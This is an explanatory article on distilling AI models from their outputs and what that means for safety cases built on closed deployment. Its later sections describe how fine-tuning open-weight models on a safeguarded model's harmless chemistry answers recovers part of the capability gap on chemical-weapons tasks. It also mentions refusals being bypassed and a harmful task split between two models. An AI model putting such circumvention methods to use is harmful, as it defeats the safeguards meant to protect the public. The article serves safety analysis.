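# Distillation of AI model outputs and the safety of controlled deployment

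## Distillation, closed models and safety cases

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training a student to imitate a more powerful teacher. Developers routinely use distillation to turn large, expensive models into small, cheap ones. They can also distill another company's model, since anyone who can buy a model's answers can train another model on them without having a copy of the original. This makes distillation a safety question as well as a commercial one, because much of the protection around the most capable models depends on their developers keeping control of them.

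### What a developer keeps and what it sells

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which set how strongly the parts of a neural network act on one another. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns requests into useful responses. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and also change it, for example by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data.

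The outputs are what the model produces when it runs, such as an explanation, a translation or a piece of code. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often hide this trace from users or show only a summary.

Most developers of leading models sell the outputs and keep the weights private. They usually do this through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection through which a customer's software sends requests to the model and receives its responses. A request and its response together are called an exchange. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access, from least to most open. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three levels allow use through a single app, then through an API, then through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model. Models at these four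 levels count as closed. At the fifth level, the developer publishes the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight, and the top two levels add the training data and code.

A controlled deployment is a closed model offered only through a service that its developer runs. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this lets the developer restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. The developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests, filter dangerous text from its inputs and outputs, and fix a flaw for every user at once. The model's safeguards are its refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules.

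An open-weight release gives up nearly all of this control. Nobody can recall the copies, a user with modest skill can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues conclude that closed models can have higher risk thresholds, since safeguards and restricted access keep some of the risk from turning into harm.

That reasoning assumes the weights stay under the company's control, which so far seems to be true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. But a company cannot withhold the model's outputs in the same way, because its product is providing them to users.

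### An ordinary training method

Even the companies that complain most about distillation accept the technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through fraudulent accounts. The same post calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic objects to covert collection on an industrial scale without permission from the teacher model's developer. Permission matters legally and commercially, but it does not affect what a student model can learn from a given set of answers.

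The meaning of "distillation" has changed. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Nathan Lambert's AI research newsletter Interconnects, traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. In that paper, a student model learned to match the probabilities a teacher model assigned to every possible output. Commercial APIs do not expose those probabilities. The term now usually refers to a simpler method, in which a developer collects text written by a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar text.

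This kind of model-written training material is called synthetic data, and Lambert thinks it is arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day. The team behind Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used millions of GPU hours to produce it. He adds that training on synthetic data from any model one does not own is arguably distillation, which would include much academic research. A blanket ban on distillation would therefore affect many people whom nobody considers a threat.

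### What a safety case argues

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, called its operational context. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. The system is presumed unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. A list of tests passed or good practices followed is not enough, because the claim has to be about outcomes. Critics reply that a well-organised argument can create false assurance when the underlying question is very hard, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work.

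An AI model's operational context is chiefly who can use the model and in what ways. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can reach through an API, while an AI assistant monitors the traffic and reports suspected violations to staff. The objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The sketch leaves a margin for the model to improve after release, through a year of better prompting and software tools and some additional training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case. These conditions all concern one system and its users.

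Such a case relies mainly on two kinds of argument. One is the inability argument, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety case template for frontier AI*: the system cannot do the dangerous thing, "even absent any safeguards". They build their template around cyberattacks. The developer first picks the easiest attacks that would still be serious, such as a person without technical training using the model to break into critical infrastructure. It then chooses test tasks that stand in for those attacks and measures whether the model brings that person up to the level of a more skilled attacker. If the model doesn't help with the easier attacks, it shouldn't help with harder ones either. This reasoning depends on how well the test tasks represent the attacks, and Goemans and colleagues require the developer to defend the choice of tasks as a separate claim.

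In a safeguard argument, the developer grants that the model could help with something dangerous but claims that refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules prevent people from using it that way. Goemans and colleagues call this "control" and phrase it as an inability that holds "given existing safeguards". When they wrote in 2024, developers still relied largely on inability arguments, whether explicitly or implicitly. Those arguments have become harder to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers have since added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safety arguments about that risk in those models therefore have to rest on the safeguards.

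Safety claims also differ in whether they still hold when someone else deploys the model. A weights-level claim is about the model itself, so it holds however the model is deployed. OpenAI had to make one in August 2025 when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, because it could not control what happened to them afterwards. It fine-tuned versions for harmful tasks and reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability. A claim that filters catch nearly all dangerous requests may be true of one company's service, but it no longer holds if someone runs the same weights without the filters.

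Unlike a safeguard argument, an inability argument can amount to a weights-level claim, but only if the testing included enough further training, because a model that fails a test as shipped may pass it after such training. Goemans and colleagues expect a safety case for an openly released model to need more foresight than one for an API, because no one can take an open model offline.

### The problem in miniature

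Suppose a company offers a closed model that is good at chemistry. It will explain why heat speeds up a reaction, balance an equation or mark a student's homework. It refuses requests for help with a weapon, and filters provide a backup if it fails to refuse. In its safety case, the company accepts that the model has enough knowledge to be dangerous and argues that the safeguards keep that knowledge from being misused.

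Suppose a customer buys many of the closed model's ordinary chemistry answers and trains an open-weight model on them, and the open model gets better at chemistry. Some of the improvement may carry over to questions the closed model would have refused, because dangerous and harmless chemistry draw on much of the same understanding. Whether the open model refuses those questions depends on its own training and on whoever holds its weights.

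The deployment worked as designed. The model refused what it was meant to refuse, and monitoring detected no dangerous exchange because none occurred. The customer may have broken a contract, since API terms have for years forbidden using outputs to build competing models, but that is a different kind of failure from a weapons question getting past the safeguards. However, some of the capability the safeguards protected is now in a model that the company can neither monitor nor withdraw. This transfer of capability from a closed model to other models through its outputs is called output leakage.

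The example is invented, but researchers have measured the effect. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on answers from safeguarded models. In one hazardous area of chemistry, this closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. That is a large share to recover from answers that had passed the safeguards as harmless, though results may differ in other fields. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a similar finding from the company's own research, that distillation can help a student model towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

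### Whose problem, and how large

People who accept all of this still disagree about what follows, partly because they disagree about who is responsible for the student. The student is a separate system, and a different developer trained it and decided whether to give it safeguards and whether to publish its weights. On a plain reading of the definition, a safety case for the teacher covers the teacher in its own context, and the student's developer is responsible for making a separate case for the student.

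Those who worry about leakage look at the whole population of models instead. Kaunismaa and colleagues describe "ecosystem level risks" that safeguards on individual outputs struggle to contain. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) complains that distilled models near the frontier have been released "without proportionally robust safeguards". The complaint is about other companies' conduct, but it also means that the developer of a teacher model can foresee what will happen to some of the model's outputs.

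There is no settled rule for assigning responsibility when a distilled model causes harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be responsible for harm when someone modifies an open-weight model. The original developer in that case at least chose to publish the weights, unlike a developer whose closed model was distilled from its answers. One could instead assess marginal risk, the risk a deployment adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. That approach relies less on blame, but the answer then depends on how much the student model gained and whether it could have learned the same things elsewhere.

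The size of the gain from distillation is also disputed, mostly in relation to Chinese developers. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, take the strongest position. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, they described distillation as the core of these companies' AI strategy and "not merely a supplement". Anthropic, which has a commercial stake, wrote in February that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

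Lambert, writing in Interconnects the same month, would not call distillation a crucial factor. He grants that it can give a very large boost to a laboratory that lacks its own training pipeline. But answers from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored attempts at a task, requires the student to generate those attempts itself. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from June, likewise describes training on frontier models' outputs as a valuable head start but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress.

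The agencies infer the importance of distillation largely from the scale and sophistication of the collection. This is weak evidence because the number of exchanges shows how much a company wanted the data but not how the data affected its models. However, Lambert's scepticism in February is also dated, because he was judging campaigns of about 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million to a single company over roughly three months.

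Neither side's evidence quite settles the safety question. Whether Chinese laboratories would fall behind without American outputs depends on the general progress of large, capable organisations that have other ways of improving their models. A safety case depends on whether distillation has given some model that people can run without safeguards more of particular dangerous abilities than it would otherwise have had. Distillation could matter a good deal to safety in this way even if it matters little to the laboratories' general progress.

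## How a model learns from another model's outputs

### From prompts to a trained student

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, along with several small models distilled from it. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so it had no reason to hide the method, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training data in some detail. An outsider who distils a closed model follows much the same steps.

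Distillation starts with a set of prompts. DeepSeek's were mostly mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a computer can usually check. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, estimates that such datasets contain around a million prompts and says that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part.

The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and collects the responses. DeepSeek collected several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. It checked some with fixed rules and used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to compare others with a reference answer. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 for other tasks, such as writing and translation.

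This filtering can make the training set more accurate than the teacher model. If the teacher solves a hard problem on one attempt in four, the filter keeps the correct attempt and drops the three failures, so the student trains only on the correct solution.

The next step is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses. DeepSeek made its small models by fine-tuning open-weight models from two other companies, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama. The student receives a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's response, and predicts the next piece of text. The training program compares this prediction with what the teacher wrote and adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer. Over hundreds of thousands of examples, the student learns to produce similar text for prompts that were not in its training data.

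Last, the developer tests the student on questions that were not in the training data. These tests usually measure ability and don't check whether the student has the teacher's other traits. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antidistillation Sampling* that a distilled model often does not inherit the teacher's resistance to misuse.

### The original method: matching probabilities

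In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used distillation to shrink models that took too much computation to run for large numbers of users. They worked with classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and give each possible label a probability. In ordinary training, a classifier learns only which label is right. A student model can also learn from the small probabilities that a trained teacher model gives the wrong labels. For a picture of a BMW, the teacher might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The difference gives the student information about how the teacher groups things.

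A good teacher is so confident, however, that its wrong answers all sit close to zero and barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues got round this with a setting called the temperature, $T$. A classifier first computes a score $z_i$, known as a logit, for each label $i$. It then turns the scores into probabilities $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A model gives its normal output probabilities at a temperature of $T=1$, and a higher temperature flattens them. For example, an image of a handwritten 2 might get scores of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". At $T=1$ the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. At $T=5$ they become 68%, 21% and 11%, which makes it easy to see that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. These flattened probabilities are called soft targets.

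The student trains at the same high temperature to match the soft targets. Where the right label is known, Hinton and colleagues found it helpful to add a second, smaller term for getting that label right. The quantity that training makes as small as possible, called the loss, is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,T^2\sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; w\,\log q_c^{(T=1)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the teacher's soft target for label $i$, and $q_i$ is the student's probability for the same label, both at temperature $T$. In the second term, $q_c$ is the student's probability for the correct label at the ordinary temperature, and $w$ is a low weight. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the first term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about $T^2$.

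On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It at first misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mainly because training without 3s had biased it against that label. Once the researchers corrected this bias, it recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

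This is an early hint that a student model can learn about a subject that was left out of its training examples. It is only a hint, because the result depended on training the student on the teacher's probabilities and on a correction by people who knew the threes were missing.

### Training on text alone

A language model is a classifier of a sort. Its labels are tokens, the words and fragments of words from which it builds text, and each time it adds one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A developer that owns the teacher can therefore apply soft targets at every position in a text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the modern loss as a mixture of two parts, apart from a small term that keeps training stable:

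$$\mathcal{L}_S = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match teacher}}$$

The first part is small when the student predicts the actual next token, and the second is small when its probabilities for all tokens match the teacher's. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

An outsider, who doesn't see the teacher's probabilities, cannot compute the second part. What remains is the text. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the loss for this case. With prompts $q_1,\dots,q_n$ and the teacher's responses $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the student minimises

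$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|}\log P_S\!\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i,\, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

The loss adds up a penalty for every token in every response. The penalty is larger the lower the probability the student assigned to the teacher's actual token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training on this loss is supervised fine-tuning. The loss is the same as the soft-target loss, but with the teacher's probabilities replaced by 100% for the token that appeared and zero for every other token.

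Suppose the teacher gave 60% to "therefore", 30% to "so" and 10% to "hence", and then wrote "therefore". An outsider who sees only that response can't tell that "so" was a good alternative and "banana" was not. Asking the same question many times would reveal the other words, and with enough samples the average text-only loss approaches the loss computed from the full probabilities at ordinary temperature. Rare alternatives take many samples to observe, since a word with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million tries. Hiding the probabilities makes each response less informative but still useful for training.

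The missing probabilities may hardly matter for a capable student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports how much students of different sizes gained from matching a teacher's probabilities. A student with 0.6 billion parameters (weights) gained 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics and 3.7 on a coding test. The mathematics score did not change at 4 billion parameters and fell by a point at 8 billion, while coding scores rose slightly at both sizes. The larger students still had room to improve, since the 4-billion one initially solved fewer than half of the olympiad problems. This is one experiment in two subjects, but it suggests that withholding probabilities protects a closed model mainly from imitation by very small models.

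Training on text is also practical for an outsider, because the student needs only the teacher's written output. The two models can come from different companies and split text into tokens differently.

### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which contributes only a term or two to the text-only loss, whereas DeepSeek's average mathematics example ran to about 6,000 tokens. The extra terms are also easier to learn from, because each line of a worked solution follows from the lines above it by a fairly small step. A student trained only on questions and answers has to learn the whole calculation without seeing the steps, and carry it out before producing any output.

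Students can also learn when a provider shows only a summary of its model's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that students trained on such summaries from commercial frontier models still recovered "nontrivial capability". It warns against assuming that summaries alone remove the risk of distillation.

Lambert is more doubtful and thinks data without the original reasoning would be very hard to train on. Both views may be right, but for different problems. A summary of the solution to a grade-school problem contains nearly every step, while a summary of a long proof or debugging session leaves out most of the wrong turns and how the model recovered from them.

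Those turning points seem to matter. Earlier research found that a few sentences in a trace, often ones that make a plan or catch a mistake, have an outsized influence on the rest. Many of the calculations in between just carry out earlier decisions. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student picks up the same pattern. They ran 128 traces through a teacher and a student and, for each model, ranked the sentences by how much attention they received from later in the text. On mathematics problems, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it, and the overlap between the models' top five sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.41. A broader test of knowledge showed changes of similar size. All of these changes are modest, and attention is an indirect sign of how a model reasons, but the results fit the idea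 that students learn when to plan and check themselves as well as how to do the individual steps.

### Grading, writing tasks and cleaning data

A developer can gain a lot from a strong model without training on its solutions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against Chinese distillers, lists reasoning traces, synthetic data, and data grading and cleaning as separate uses.

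Writing tasks is the simplest of these. A developer who needs more prompts can ask the teacher to write them, along with their solutions. Cleaning means having a model go through existing material to remove duplicates, junk and subtle errors. According to Interconnects, most distillation is of this rather benign kind, and uses many tokens of model output to refine a small amount of good training text.

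A model can also learn from another model indirectly. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes developers who use a commercial model to create training data for a small, specialised model, such as one that converts PDF files to clean text. They then run the small model on huge numbers of documents and train another model on the resulting text. The commercial model has contributed to the final model, but most of the knowledge in it came from the people who wrote the documents. Counting such cases as distillation makes the practice look widespread but gives little indication of how much capability is transferred from the commercial model.

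Training a student on another model's grades is closer to ordinary distillation. In reinforcement learning, the student's attempts must be scored. Fixed rules can check a sum, but no simple rule can score an essay or decide whether a program translated into another programming language still does everything it did before. For such tasks, developers have a capable model judge the attempts. DeepSeek did this with its own models. It had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses, four times per pair with the order shuffled, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It then used 66,000 of these pairs to train a separate model to score helpfulness.

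When the teacher only grades the student's attempts, none of the teacher's writing needs to enter the student's training data. The student learns from the teacher's judgement of which attempts are better, which can still change its behaviour a great deal. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude this way in about 150,000 exchanges. Lambert doubts that this achieved much, because grading during reinforcement learning is messy and the strongest models are too expensive to use at the volume it needs. So few exchanges look more like a small experiment or a first step towards an in-house grader.

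Newer methods combine imitation and feedback. Imitation has a weakness, because the teacher's responses only show how to continue from what a strong model has written so far. A weaker student soon makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, and the examples don't show how to continue from there. On-policy distillation addresses this by using the student's own attempts in training. Companies that own the teacher already use various forms of these methods. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers merging several specialised models into one and having a model learn from a better version of itself.

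An outsider can do something similar with text alone. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model could consult a stronger model on long tasks. It then trained by scoring its own attempts with the advice as a reference, instead of copying the advice directly. The student scored 59.8 on the test tasks without the stronger model's help. A version that imitated the advice scored 55.4, and one that could refer only to its own past successes scored 52.1. In this experiment, access to the stronger model added 7.7 points, and more than half of that gain depended on using the advice for scoring rather than imitation.

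### How much students gain

In 2023 many people in the industry believed that imitation had nearly closed the gap between open and closed models. Developers had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's responses, and the team behind one of them, Vicuna, claimed it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online.

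Models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned its confident, well-organised style, but on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving they did no better than the models they had started from, and some did worse. More imitation data did not help. In the first evaluation, human raters who did not know which model had written each answer judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but raters who were not experts often missed errors.

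Gudibande and colleagues got much better results from a narrower attempt. They used ChatGPT to generate about 6,000 examples of a single kind of factual question, and a student model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. They concluded that imitating one skill was feasible, but that broadly matching ChatGPT would take either an enormous and varied dataset or a better starting model.

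DeepSeek's distilled models of 2025 started from better base models and had far more training data. The dataset contained about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly thirty times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used, and was mostly reasoning traces with checked answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the Qwen-based students with their teacher on three tests: AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students; MATH, a larger set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

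| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored 3 points below R1 on MATH and 9 points below it on GPQA. The smallest still solved most of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

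These results conflict less with those of 2023 than they appear to. Mathematics and code made up three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples and about 92% of the tokens, so the AIME and MATH problems were of the kind the students had trained on. This is similar to the narrow imitation that had already worked in 2023, but on a far larger scale.

The table doesn't show how much of each score came from distillation, because the students' starting models could already do some mathematics. Epoch AI tried to measure this by estimating how much more computing an ordinary model would have needed in its initial training to score as well. It estimated several times more for GPQA and at least hundreds of times more for MATH. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch guesses with low confidence that distillation improves efficiency "several-fold". The evidence for this broader figure is thin. It includes Olmo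 3, which beat its rivals with a sixth of the training tokens, but only partly because of distillation.

A developer can also train a model without a teacher. DeepSeek trained one version of its model, R1-Zero, purely by reinforcement learning, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, higher than any of the distilled students in the table. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* emphasizes this result because it attributes the big jumps in ability to practice on a model's own attempts. But R1-Zero was a very large model. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek got better results with small models by distilling them than by training them directly with reinforcement learning. So a teacher seems to be most useful to those who can only train or run a small model.

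Measurements in 2026 shifted to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. In *ActionOPD* (2026), students with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned from a teacher's choice of actions and improved by an average of 3.3 to 6.9 points across four benchmarks not used in training. The 9-billion-parameter student in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* scored 30.3 on tests of software and command-line work outside its training, compared with 30.6 for a 35-billion-parameter model of the same generation. These gains are smaller than those in school mathematics, but they were measured on unfamiliar tests, where a student cannot rely on the tasks closely resembling its training examples.

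### What limits the gain

The student's size is the most obvious limit on what it can learn. Every score in the table above falls as the student shrinks, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. The student's prior knowledge also matters. In the 2023 experiments, starting from a larger base model improved results far more than adding imitation data did. A fairly small set of responses can teach a model to make better use of what it knows, but it can't replace the vast amount of text used in initial training.

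Busbridge and colleagues give the most careful account of how these factors combine. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's error at guessing the next token. Its only inputs are the student's size, the amount of distillation data and the teacher's own error. The teacher's size and length of training affected the student only through the teacher's error.

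Busbridge and colleagues found that a better teacher produced a better student only up to a point, beyond which the student got worse. A stronger teacher's probabilities were harder for the student to match, and eventually this difficulty outweighed the benefit of the teacher's quality. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The experiments used the teacher's full probabilities and measured error on ordinary web text, so the exact formula for the student's error may not carry over to an outsider training on purchased answers.

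Lambert says that open projects have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one. In contrast, *ActionOPD* found that the better of its two teachers produced better students at both sizes. These findings are compatible, because a comparison of two teachers cannot rule out that even stronger teachers would produce worse students.

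The kind of teacher can matter more than its score. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared a reasoning model with an ordinary instruction-following model as teachers. Both had 8 billion parameters and performed equally well on a labelling task. The reasoning model's students wrote better summaries than the other model's students and did about as well at labelling. The students had under a billion parameters each, and some of the test sets were small, so this result is suggestive at most.

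A student model can outperform its teacher. Some students in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments did, and filtering for correct answers gives a student better examples than the teacher produces on average. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

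Coverage is the limit that matters most for safety. A closed model's developer can refuse some requests, but a student may still improve on subjects missing from the responses it collects. The broad imitators of 2023 barely improved outside what their data covered. The agents of 2026 did improve on unfamiliar benchmarks, probably because different computer tasks use many of the same skills. Kaunismaa and colleagues similarly found that harmless chemistry answers helped with hazardous chemistry. Improvement on a missing subject seems to depend on whether it draws on the same skills and knowledge as the subjects covered, and a filter that sorts requests by topic does not test for this overlap.

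Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats ordinary training only until there is enough data and computing power for a student to do at least as well without a teacher. This suggests that a teacher saves effort but does not give the student abilities it couldn't otherwise gain. The saving may be just a convenience for a large laboratory, but a group with little money or computing power may be unable to train a comparable model without it.

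### What it costs

DeepSeek's dataset has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, an outsider would pay about $108,000 to buy that much text from a closed model. The total scales directly with the price.

$$804{,}745 \times 5{,}355 \times \frac{\$25}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$108{,}000$$

At $10 per million tokens, the bill would be about $43,000. Filtering raises the cost because the outsider also pays for the responses it discards. If it bought four responses for every one it kept, the cost at $25 per million tokens would be about $430,000.

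CNAS estimates that a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection of more than $1 billion by 2027. Even the $430,000 is about 0.2% of the cost of a $200 million run.

The comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because the two sums are for different things. The outsider gets a small model that is strong in a few subjects, built on an open-weight model that somebody else has already paid for. The estimate also leaves out the cost of staff, computing power for fine-tuning, prompts and failed attempts. A laboratory trying to improve a large general model needs much more text. Interconnects estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February complaint came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, which would cost $3.75 million to $10 million at the same assumed price. Even so, the buyer can pay as it goes and stop at any time, while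 a company that trains a frontier model must commit to a large computing cluster before it knows what it will get.

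## Dangerous capabilities learned from permitted outputs

The gains described so far came mostly in subjects that closed models are allowed to discuss, such as mathematics and programming. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether a teacher's harmless answers also improve a student's abilities in chemical weapons, a subject the teacher refuses to help with. Their study, released in January 2026 and later presented at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, seems to be the most detailed public measurement of how much dangerous capability a student can gain from answers that a developer is willing to sell.

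### The experiment

Kaunismaa and colleagues describe an open-weight model without its refusals as willing but not very capable, and a safeguarded frontier model as capable but unwilling. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning could produce an open model that is both willing and capable.

The researchers started with four open-weight models, in versions that no longer refuse requests: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. The main teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model.

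The researchers fine-tuned each student on 5,000 of the teacher's answers about harmless chemistry, which totaled about 9.7 million tokens. At the $25 per million tokens assumed earlier, this text would cost about $240. The researchers also removed material that looked useful for weapons. A real attacker would have no reason to do this, but the researchers wanted any improvement to come from harmless material, which a better filter for dangerous requests would not have caught.

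Each student then attempted eight tasks connected with chemical weapons, taken from an earlier study of Anthropic's filters. The student worked alone at this stage, whereas earlier work by Jones and colleagues showed that a person can complete a harmful task by dividing it between two models that are each safe.

Fine-tuning might change a model's scores regardless of the training data, so the researchers also trained the same models on two other datasets of broadly similar size. One consisted of open chemistry textbooks, to represent publicly available information. The other contained the student model's own answers to harmless chemistry questions, to test whether the procedure helped without a stronger teacher.

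### Performance gap recovered

The study reports its results as the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the distance between a weak model and a strong one that the fine-tuning closes:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{F - W}{S - W}$$

Here $W$ is the weak model's score before fine-tuning and $F$ is its score afterwards. $S$ is the score of the strong model, which in this study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusals bypassed.

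Suppose the weak model scores 2.0, the strong model scores 4.0 and the fine-tuned student scores 2.8. The student has gained 0.8 points out of a possible 2.0, so it has recovered 40% of the gap. A student that started at 3.5 and rose to 3.7 would also have recovered 40%, because it gained 0.2 points out of a possible 0.5. The percentage therefore doesn't show how many points the student gained, or whether anyone could use its answers to make a weapon.

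Kaunismaa and colleagues calculated the figure for each task and averaged the results with equal weight. They left out any task on which the strong model's lead was too small to distinguish from noise. Averaging can hide large differences between tasks. A student that recovered 180% of the gap on one task and 20% on another would average 100%, the same as if it had matched the strong model on both, even though it was still far behind on the second.

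### What the students gained

Llama 3.3 70B improved the most of the four students, recovering 38.8% of the gap on average. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, improved the least, recovering 24.7%. Training on the students' own answers produced small or negative changes. Training on the textbooks made Llama 3.3 70B slightly worse (−4.6%). The researchers also rewrote the textbooks as questions and answers to check whether the format was the problem, but the result was −1.7%, which is indistinguishable from no change.

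The comparison with textbooks suggests that the teacher contributed something students could not get from public explanations of chemistry, but it is a fairly weak test of what is publicly available. School and undergraduate textbooks mostly explain principles, whereas the test tasks required detailed, practical answers like the teacher's. The study's baselines also don't include a student trained on answers from a strong open-weight model. That comparison would matter for marginal risk because it would show how much a closed teacher adds to what anyone can already download.

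The students seem to have gained general skill in chemistry more than hazardous facts. For four of the tasks, the researchers checked how often Llama 3.3 70B named a correct overall method in 40 responses per task. On one task the rate rose from zero to 11% after fine-tuning, so the student had apparently learned a dangerous fact, or begun to use one, without seeing it in the training data. The rate fell from 23% to zero on another task and hardly changed on the other two. The student's gains tended to be smallest on the tasks that depended most on knowing a correct method.

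A better teacher made a large difference. When Llama 3.3 70B trained on answers from Claude Opus 4, a newer model, it recovered 71.1% of the gap, and on one task it reached about 180%. But both figures measure the gap to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using the invented scores again, suppose the newer teacher scores 5.0 and its student reaches 3.4. The student has recovered 70% of the gap to the old model, which scored 4.0, but only 47% of the gap to its own teacher. The 71.1% therefore means that the same open-weight model came much closer to the recent frontier, but not necessarily close to Opus 4. Each successive Anthropic and OpenAI release that the researchers tried was a better teacher by this measure.

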